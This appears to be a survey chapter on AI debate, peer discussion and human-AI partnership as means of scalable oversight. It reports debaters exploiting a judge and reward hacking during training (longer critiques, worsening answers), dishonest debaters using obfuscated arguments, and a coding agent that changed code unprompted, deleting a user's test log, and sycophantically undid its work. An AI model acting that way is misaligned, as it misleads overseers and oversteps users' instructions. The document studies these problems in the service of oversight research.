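| **Start** | Two agents receive a question, and each has an answer to defend | Several agents receive a question, and each answers it alone |
| **Turns** | Each argues for its answer and attacks the other's | Each reads the others' answers and reasoning, then updates its own answer |
| **End** | After a fixed number of turns | After a fixed number of rounds, or once enough agents agree |
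| **Decision** | A judge picks the winner | The agents' common answer stands, or else the most frequent one |
| **Each agent's aim** | To convince the judge | To find the right answer |

Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same. Most later experiments assign the answers instead, which guarantees a disagreement but forces one agent to defend a falsehood. Peer discussions differ mainly in their stopping rule. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a version with an odd number of agents that stops as soon as more than half of them give the same answer, so no discussion takes place if they do so at the start.

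Some systems mix the two. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced MAD, in which two agents argue "tit for tat". A judge manages the exchange, which it can end early, and extracts a final solution.

### Equal debaters and an unequal judge

A judged debate is zero-sum between the debaters, although both serve whoever set it up, like the two agents that argue over the company's contract. Designers usually make the debaters as equal as they can. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with the same word limit. Because judges can favour whoever speaks second, both copies wrote their arguments at the same time, and the researchers ran every debate in both orders. Some formats give the debaters different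 roles. In the format used by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer produces an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it, but neither can give the other orders or reject its work.

The inequality in a debate is between the debaters and the judge. The judge has the authority to decide, but the debaters typically know more or reason better, which is the reason for holding a debate.

Liu and colleagues' four-mode scheme puts debate in the unequal row, even though the adversaries in a debate are the debaters, who are equals. Counting the judge in MAD, one of their examples, would make the participants unequal, but the judge is not the debaters' adversary. Peer discussion fits the row even less well, because it has no judge and its participants share a goal. It belongs under cooperative interaction, which the scheme describes as equals dividing the reasoning between them.

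### What debaters need to be good at

Irving and colleagues illustrate judged debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and leaves out all other considerations, such as the beaches and the weather. Refuting a single point is enough to win, so a debater has to find the weakest step in the other side's case.

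An agent also has to anticipate the rebuttal. If Alice had known about the expedited service, she would have looked for a different objection. She can't switch from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, because Bob has already shown that Alaska was not the best answer, and under these rules an agent that switches loses.

In peer discussion, an agent should change its answer when it is wrong but keep a correct answer when the others disagree. These goals conflict because an agent that concedes more readily is more likely to accept other agents' mistakes as well as their corrections. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", possibly because developers train models to please people. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer discussions and better final answers.

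When a single agent reviews its own work, it tends to stop producing new ideas once it is confident in a solution, even if the solution is wrong. Liang and colleagues call this "degeneration of thought." An opposing agent can raise the objections that the first agent misses, but Liang and colleagues got good results only when the opposition was modest and a judge could stop the debate early.

Agents in a judged debate also need a way to concede that nobody knows the answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance, provided it can defend the claim that the question is too hard. Without that condition, an agent could win any debate by saying that nothing is certain.

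### The comparison with PSPACE

The theoretical case for judged debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, and a judge can learn the answers to questions far too hard to work out alone.

Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". The range of questions H can settle grows with the length of the debate:

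- With no debaters, H answers the question q itself. It can settle problems in the class P.
- If Alice may supply evidence x, the answer is yes when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that some evidence convinces the judge. This gives the class NP.
- If Bob may reply with y, the answer is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that Alice has evidence that survives every reply. This gives Σ₂P, a larger class as far as anyone knows.
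- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the result is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. At least one of these figures must be false, and Bob points to the second. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again picks the false half. After two more divisions, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge only needs to check that 15 = 3 × 5. Each division halves the range, so exposing a false count of the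 primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take only 100 divisions, although nobody could check all those numbers one by one.

The theorem assumes optimal play, so Bob must always know which half contains the lie, which takes an enormous amount of computing for very large ranges. Training would also have to find the optimal strategies, and the judge must never err on the last, simple question. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also worry that people judge arguments by what they already believe, in which case a true but unwelcome conclusion could lose the debate.

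"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with handwritten digits. A judge trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, then saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing six pixels in total. This raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these games, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its claim during the game, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, a protection that debates in words lack.

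### Arguments that are too hard to refute

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes had observed in earlier experiments. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many difficult claims, one of which is false. The honest debater may know that there must be a flaw but be unable to find it and show it to the judge.

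*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution, with proofs that assume both debaters have only polynomial computing power. The judge needs only a constant number of human judgements. However, a debater must be able to write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

Prover-estimator debate avoids the full write-out by asking the opponent only for probabilities. Alice, the prover, divides her case into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then has to pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice's case has a flaw that neither of them can locate, she can't show that any of Bob's estimates is unreasonable, so Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove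 that an honest Bob can win on average with about as much computing as a dishonest Alice uses.

This protection against false arguments also rules out some true ones. Suppose a case has 100 independent steps that must all be correct. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9%, the whole case has a probability of about 90%. If he gives each 99%, this falls to 37%, and Alice may be unable to prove that such a small difference is a mistake. The proof that an honest Alice can win therefore requires her to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later corrected the error.

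### Experiments with judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first strong results for debate with language models. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, the paper also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge asks it questions.

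| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| **Person** | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the other. Judges became less accurate when the researchers did the same with consultants, who argue without an opponent. This is good evidence that an opponent makes it harder for a persuader to mislead a judge, but these judges' main handicap was that they hadn't read the story, and genuine quotations could make up for that.

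*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The judge models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newer studies test more precisely when debate helps a judge.

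Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles in which the judge could see everything. Their score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised it by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. A pair of Qwen models gained 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt. The other two pairs gained nothing. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but anyone can test whether their models meet both conditions before relying on a debate.

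Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments, and a single independent critique gave almost all the benefit. This fits poorly with the theory, in which debate gets its power from the number of turns.

Carro and colleagues compared human and machine judges in October 2026. They recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know, so that about half began with a false belief. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but changed little after consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is modest, since guessing would give 50%. Among models without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the others showed no significant change.

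The weakest judges may not need the models to oppose each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement together before a judge decides. For one pair of models, the cooperative format did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. A strong judge can probably learn from parts of the conflict that a weak judge can't follow.

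It is still uncertain whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models arguing for false claims persuaded people who were initially unsure as often as models arguing for true claims did. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. However, each person heard only one side, so the study did not test whether a second debater could have refuted the false claims.

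### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training, where the judge's verdict serves as the reward. A model trained by a weaker judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve mathematics problems as "Alice" and to criticise the solutions as "Bob". A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

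Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her answers got worse. Adding Bob kept accuracy near its peak for many more training steps, though it raised the peak only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak because developers would use debate where no answer key exists, so they could not tell when to stop training a model that was getting worse.

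Bob also exploited the judge, which favoured longer critiques. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also restricted what an honest critic could explain. An extra turn did help in this study. When the researchers weakened the judge further, letting Alice reply to Bob made up for it.

### Discussion or voting

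Du and colleagues mostly tested three copies of ChatGPT over two rounds. On arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among separate copies 69.0%, and discussion 81.8%. On school mathematics, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. In some cases, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Liang and colleagues' version with a judge let GPT-3.5 outperform the stronger GPT-4 on a difficult benchmark.

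Comparing a group with a single agent can be misleading, however, because a vote improves accuracy without any discussion. Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of each other:

- all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343;
- exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441.

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five agents, the figure is 83.7%. If the three agents discussed the question before voting and then scored 78%, the discussion would have contributed nothing. If they always made the same mistakes, voting wouldn't help, and they would still be right only 70% of the time.

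In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the effects of voting and discussion separately. They gave five agents questions from seven benchmarks and compared a vote on the first answers with several forms of discussion. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of discussion 73.8% and a plain vote 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Much of the gain that earlier work had credited to discussion thus came from voting on several answers.

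Voting's higher average with Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and two rounds of open discussion scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and the same form of discussion averaged 73.4%. Discussion did better on some of them, such as common-sense questions.

Choi and colleagues also explain why discussion might not help on average. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose it contains seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 70% of the time. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it sees. If it sees three answers from agents like itself, it can expect to add 2.1 right balls and 0.9 wrong ones, and its expected belief in the right answer is

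(7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3) = 0.7,

exactly what it was before. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Any one discussion can move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. It therefore leaves out the benefit expected of discussion, that good arguments persuade more often than bad ones and so move beliefs towards the truth. The experiments support this assumption, since the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. Choi and colleagues also tested how much accuracy would improve if beliefs did drift towards the truth. When they locked in each correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. This needs an answer key, so they also tried having agents keep any answer that matched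 the majority. That raised accuracy after two rounds of open discussion to about 76%, still just below a plain vote.

Discussion still shows little advantage over voting in newer models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three agents discussing for three rounds with a vote among nine separate answers, which takes a similar amount of computation. Across 23 small models, discussion had no advantage on any of four tasks, and voting was 2.3 points better on common-sense questions.

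### When discussion spreads errors

Discussion can make mistakes harder to notice even when it leaves accuracy unchanged. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that three rounds of discussion improved majority answers only a little but made agents more likely to be unanimously wrong. Over twelve rounds, the number of effectively independent voters also fell. Three agents that are always right or wrong together count as one voter, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

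Debate works better between different models than between copies of the same model. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed groups overturned 63.7% of wrong majority answers from the first round, compared with 42.9% for the copies. Most of the corrections came in the first exchange, which is a reason to keep discussions short.

Carro and colleagues found a similar difference when they gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic, then had them read a debate and discuss it in panels. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct view in 16.5% of cases and a false one in 8.6%. In panels of seven mixed models with different personas, minority judges gave up a correct view in 11.1% of cases and a false one in 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but when three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus,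 accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Discussion also made little difference to the accuracy of human judges. Groups who had read a debate were right 63.0% of the time before discussing it and 62.2% afterwards. Combining their individual votes, weighted by confidence, gave the best result for human judges, 65.3%.

### Debate between a person and an agent

In nearly all this work, people only judge. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, considers debates in which a person is one of the debaters, and proposes five conditions:

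- both sides share a goal;
- each has good reasons for its position, based on its own understanding of the problem;
- each can explain its position to the other;
- clear criteria exist for judging the outcome;
- both can learn from the debate and do better next time.

This kind of debate requires a shared goal, which distinguishes it from a negotiation over price. A lawyer and an agent who disagree about clause 31 could easily meet this condition, since both are trying to protect the client. Agreeing on criteria for judging the debate is harder, because nobody can run a test to see whether a contract is safe. If the lawyer decides who has won, the agent has to persuade its own opponent, who can end the debate at any time.

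Li found hardly any research on such debates. In the closest experiment, also by Carro and colleagues, people read a debate about a question and then discussed it with two models, each arguing for one of the two answers. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The models had no stake in being right, since the researchers had assigned their positions, so the experiment only appeared to meet Li's second condition.

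## Partnership between people and AI agents

A person and an agent can also work on a problem together without defending opposite answers. In the four-mode scheme, this is a symbiotic partnership, an interaction between equals. The field took the term from the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who had a much less equal arrangement in mind.

### Licklider's division of labour

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology. The fig tree can't reproduce without the one insect species that pollinates it, and the insect depends on the tree for food because its larvae feed inside the tree's ovary. This is a symbiosis because two very different organisms depend on each other, regardless of rank.

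Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two arrangements that already existed. In the first, a person supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine extends the person's arm or eye. In the second, engineers have tried to automate everything, and people do the work that the engineers failed to automate.

In 1957, J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours to find out what a computer could usefully take over. About 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures and then saw the answer within seconds. The record covers only one man, who hoped he was not typical, but it explains the division of labour he proposed.

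People would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle situations too unlikely for anyone to have programmed for. Computers would test the hypotheses against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. They could also help with diagnosis and with recognising what was relevant, but would have "a clearly secondary status" in that work.

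Licklider thought this would be temporary. He expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought the period of symbiosis might last 10 years or 500.

"Symbiotic" came to imply equal standing only later, when *Nature's Insight* used it for what Xi and colleagues had called equal partnership. Dependence and equality can easily occur separately. A lawyer and an agent that searches thousands of old contracts may each need the other to do the job, even if the lawyer makes every decision. Two reviewers with the same skills are equals, but either could do the job alone.

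### What a partner has to work out

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use a coding agent on 33 open issues in software projects they knew well. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The sessions still show in detail what a person needs from a partner.

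The agent first has to infer a goal that the person has only partly stated. Partly stated goals are a common source of trouble in ordinary chatbot conversations too. Shao and colleagues found misunderstanding, error or other friction in 49.7% of about 250,000 conversations. In 42.0% of the cases with friction, a vague request and the model's misreading of it made each other worse. Some of the knowledge the agent lacks is hard to put into a request. One developer in the Microsoft study knew the project well enough to tell from how long the tests were taking that they were failing.

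The agent also has to judge when to ask and when to act. It suggested next steps in 62% of its responses, but the developers replied to only 7% of them. Many suggestions were vague, or proposed moving on while the code still needed fixing. The agent also changed code after 38% of the prompts that had not asked for changes. One developer was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests without being told to, which deleted the log.

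Explanations have to suit the reader. Several developers complained about long ones, and one searched the web for a link that was already in the agent's reply. Huang and colleagues derive a standard for this from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. A partner should be sincere, stay relevant to the task, be easy to follow, and give as much information as the task needs without overwhelming the other party.

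The hardest requirement for an agent is to adapt to the person while taking into account who is more likely to be right. The agent in the Microsoft study tended to agree with whatever the developer had said last. One developer trusted it less after noticing that it would undo a change as soon as the developer called the change wrong. Another avoided the problem by asking open questions, such as whether a change could have negative consequences. The agent then reconsidered its work, and the developer learned of unnecessary checks elsewhere in the code. A good partner would defer to a developer on the project's conventions, but not on how a programming language works.

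### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts the first two demands into mathematical form. In earlier methods, a machine watched a person and inferred the person's goal. But a robot that watches someone make coffee should not end up trying to get coffee for itself. These methods also assume that the person acts as if the robot weren't there, which rules out teaching, explaining and answering questions.

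Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human H and a robot R. It consists of:

- a set of states s that the world can be in, and a set of actions for each player;
- probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) that the world moves to state s′ after the two players act;
- a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants and which only the human can see;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive;
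- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), which both players know, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

The human and the robot both try to maximise the same expected total discounted reward, E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]. The robot can't do this well without learning about the reward parameter θ, which gives it a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, even though the rules don't specify either behaviour.

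An example in the paper, in which a robot makes office supplies, lets us calculate the value of a question. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose the robot considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

If the robot acts at once, making either 90 paperclips or 90 staples has an expected value of 90 × 0.5 = 45. Making 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot chooses this option.

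Suppose it first asks whether the person needs paperclips more than staples. If the answer is yes, θ lies between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75, so 90 paperclips are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5. If the answer is no, 90 staples are worth the same. Asking is therefore better than acting without asking, as long as the interruption reduces the value by less than 17.5.

A second question would rarely be worth asking, because even a robot that knew θ exactly could expect only about 67.8. A question has value only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. If the robot had known from the start that θ was at least 0.6, the first question would have been worthless, because 90 paperclips would be the best choice whatever the person said.

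The person's behaviour should change as well. In the paper's version, the robot can't ask questions, but it watches the person make two items first. Take a person with θ = 0.52, who slightly prefers paperclips. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each item is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two paperclips. But a robot that sees this may conclude that paperclips matter more and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that the two matter about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as one would alone is not always the best way to teach.

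An assistance game is easier to solve than the general team problem, which is NEXP-complete, because the players share all information except θ, which only the human knows. The best joint policy therefore needs to depend only on the state of the world and the robot's current belief about θ, and a single planner can search for it.

This still left a large computing problem, and for years researchers solved only games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. Each correct block earns both of them a point, and each wrong one loses them a point. With a standard training method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing because its early guesses were usually wrong. It did better when a network was trained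 to predict the person's actions and rewards, and a separate search procedure used those predictions to plan.

In simulations, a model of a human player completed 70.8% of the house with 200 building actions when working alone, and 79.8% with 158 actions when working with the assistant. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant could not ask questions, but it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

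Laidlaw and colleagues also use the theory to explain why chatbots ask too few questions. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of single replies. A question delays the answer, and its benefit comes only in a later turn that the rating doesn't cover. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person's goal is achieved in the end.

Two papers from July 2026 make the theory more practical and show its limits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a method that a robot can run in real time. The method solves the game exactly in a class of cases where one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interaction between a person and an assistant. Its algorithms guarantee the pair a long-run average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy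 would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

The assistance game assumes that the person knows θ from the beginning and that θ never changes. It leaves out the help Licklider wanted from computers with problems that nobody had yet managed to formulate. A lawyer may start out looking for the cheapest supply contract and decide, after reading the clause on data leaks, that limiting the client's liability matters more. If the agent had asked at the start which mattered more, the lawyer would have confidently chosen price, and that answer would soon have been out of date.

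The game also fits poorly into the row for equals. Neither player can give the other orders, but the reward they share is the human's, and the robot has no preferences of its own to weigh against the human's.

### Better than the person, or better than either

Complementarity means that a human and an AI do better together than either would alone. People often confuse it with the weaker result of doing better than the human alone. If a lawyer and an agent each judge whether 100 clauses are safe, and the lawyer is right about 80 and the agent about 90, the pair must be right about more than 90 to show complementarity, but only more than 80 to beat the lawyer.

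| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer right** | 74 | 6 |
| **Lawyer wrong** | 16 | 4 |

The lawyer and the agent disagree about 22 clauses, and the lawyer decides those. If the lawyer tosses a coin each time, the pair can expect to get 74 + 11 = 85 right. This is five more than the lawyer alone would get but five fewer than the agent alone, so a study that compared the pair only with the lawyer would report a success.

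Always siding with the agent gets 90 of the 100 clauses right, so the lawyer adds nothing. To achieve complementarity, which means doing better together than either would alone, the lawyer must settle at least 17 of the 22 disagreements correctly. The maximum is 96, because both are wrong about the other four clauses. The pair's possible gain therefore depends on how different their mistakes are, and how much of it they achieve depends on the lawyer's ability to tell who is right. Licklider predicted only the weaker result that the partnership would do much better than "man alone".

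*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The combinations therefore typically lacked complementarity, which requires outperforming both.

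The results varied widely between tasks. On decision tasks, such as classifying an image, combinations did worse than the better party by 0.27. On creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did better by 0.19, although this figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero and came from about a tenth of the comparisons. Combinations beat the human by 0.46 when the human was the better party, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to ignore advice about it.

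These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved anything like a present-day agent. If the pattern still holds, better models have made complementarity harder to reach in decision tasks, because the AI now outperforms the person more often. Creative work may have changed less, since a person can combine parts of several drafts instead of choosing between two answers.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 field experiment, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues had several hundred professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI language model. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher, so a second person added very little once AI was available. Technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff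 commercial ones when they worked without AI, but both groups proposed a mixture when they used it.

Ju and Aral, in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had more than 2,000 people produce advertisements, each paired with another person or an agent. People paired with an agent produced at least 50% more per person and wrote better text, but pairs of people produced better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

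Both experiments show that an AI can replace much of what a human colleague contributes to such tasks. Neither can establish complementarity, because neither tested the AI doing the whole job alone. Both used models of the GPT-4 generation, and the missing comparison matters more for stronger models, which may be able to do alone what an agent in 2025 needed a partner to do.

The developers at Microsoft did better when they took an active part. Those who divided an issue into steps and reviewed each one succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue. Developers resolved 11 of the 14 issues for which they wrote some code themselves, but only 5 of the other 15. These figures are only suggestive because there were so few issues, and developers may have been more active on issues they understood better. Kumar and colleagues expect the lessons about collaboration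 to outlast the agent they tested, because people change more slowly than models. They seem right about the need to explain what one wants, but less so about the benefit of writing some of the code by hand.

### How common equal partnership is

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) examined 53 papers containing 54 experiments on human-AI teams and classified the teams with a scheme that psychologists had developed for human teams. Five types covered most of the experiments.

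| Type of team | Experiments | Who leads | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One member | Different |
| Ad hoc dependency (three or more members) | 11 | Shared | Different |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One member | Different |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | Shared | Interchangeable |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Shared | Interchangeable |

In the largest group of experiments, the AI recommends an answer and the person makes the final decision. Across all the experiments, humans managed others in 20 and advised in 4, while AIs managed in 2 and advised in 32. Hughes and Habli doubt that such an AI assistant is more than a tool, since the person could do the whole task without it.

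Only seven of the 54 experiments, those in the last two rows of the table, had both shared leadership and interchangeable roles. Most of these were games, such as one in which a person and an AI drive cars around a pitch and try to score goals. But interchangeable roles are an odd requirement for partnership. Licklider's partners were supposed to differ, and a surgeon and an anaesthetist can be equals without being able to swap places. If shared leadership is enough, 22 experiments count as partnerships. The review covers only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. One person did the classifying, so a second reader might have counted somewhat differently.

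Little research examines how people and AI agents would make decisions as equals. Huang and colleagues reserve the word "collaboration" for an equal partnership with two-way communication and shared decisions, and leave it out of their survey of cooperation. Existing methods for joint decisions mostly use a statistical formula to combine a person's answer with a model's. These methods do not require the person and the model to communicate, and they work mainly for sorting items into categories.

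Shao and colleagues' study comes closer to everyday use because it draws on 249,834 conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 25 April and 9 May 2026. An AI model rated each conversation on the five-level Human Agency Scale.

| Level | Share of rated conversations |
|---|---|
| H1 and H2: the AI works alone or with minimal human input | 18.2% |
| H4: the human leads and the AI assists | 72% |
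| H3 (equal partnership) and H5 (continuous human involvement) together | About 10% |

Equal partnership therefore accounts for at most a tenth of these conversations. The AI had the larger role mostly in producing documents. It worked alone or nearly alone in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides, but in 4.9% of those about personal medical questions. Conversations differed widely even within one kind of task, so the task alone does not determine how the person and the AI divide the work.

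The true share of equal partnerships could be higher, because H3 also requires the pair to outperform either party alone, which nobody can tell from a transcript. The checks on the ratings were also limited. The team compared the model's labels with human ones on ten conversations for each feature, found 56% agreement, and revised the instructions until the labels matched on those same ten. Human-led conversations, at 72%, would still be the most common type even if many labels were wrong, but the figures for smaller categories may be unreliable.

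The conversations also come only from the chatbot, not from Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code, where people hand over longer pieces of work and the share of H1 and H2 is probably higher. The developers at Microsoft did use an agent, and when asked afterwards about its role, they saw it more as an assistant than as a colleague. Like managers, they left the details to the agent at first and gave most of their expert advice as feedback on its work.

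### Who has the last word

Equal partnership between people and AI agents is rare, and Xu (2026) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that it would also be undesirable. Xu accepts that people and AI systems can collaborate, with each side taking the initiative and keeping track of what the other is doing, but insists that humans must lead and keep ultimate authority. Other critics, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, object even to calling an AI a teammate, because people who think of it as one may give up control and oversight.

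The best argument for equality is that a person with the final say can reject a better-informed agent's correct answer. In the example of the 100 clauses, letting the lawyer decide every disagreement lowered the pair's score from 90 to 85 when the lawyer had no good way of choosing. The meta-analysis also supports this, since combinations of people and AI did worst where the AI was stronger than the person.

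Another argument is that an agent that merely obeys contributes little judgement. Kumar and colleagues want agents that challenge developers instead of agreeing with them. But this requires only that the agent raise objections without being asked and maintain them under pressure. The developer who got useful criticism by asking open questions did so without giving the agent any power over the decision. A subordinate agent that objects when it disagrees may therefore provide most of what people hope to gain from an equal partner, leaving only the dispute over whether an agent's objection should ever bind the person.

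Xu gives two kinds of reason why it should not. One is that AI can't handle many complex or unfamiliar situations by itself. This argument weakens with each new generation of models, much as Licklider expected. The other is that people must be able to hold someone responsible, however capable the agent is.

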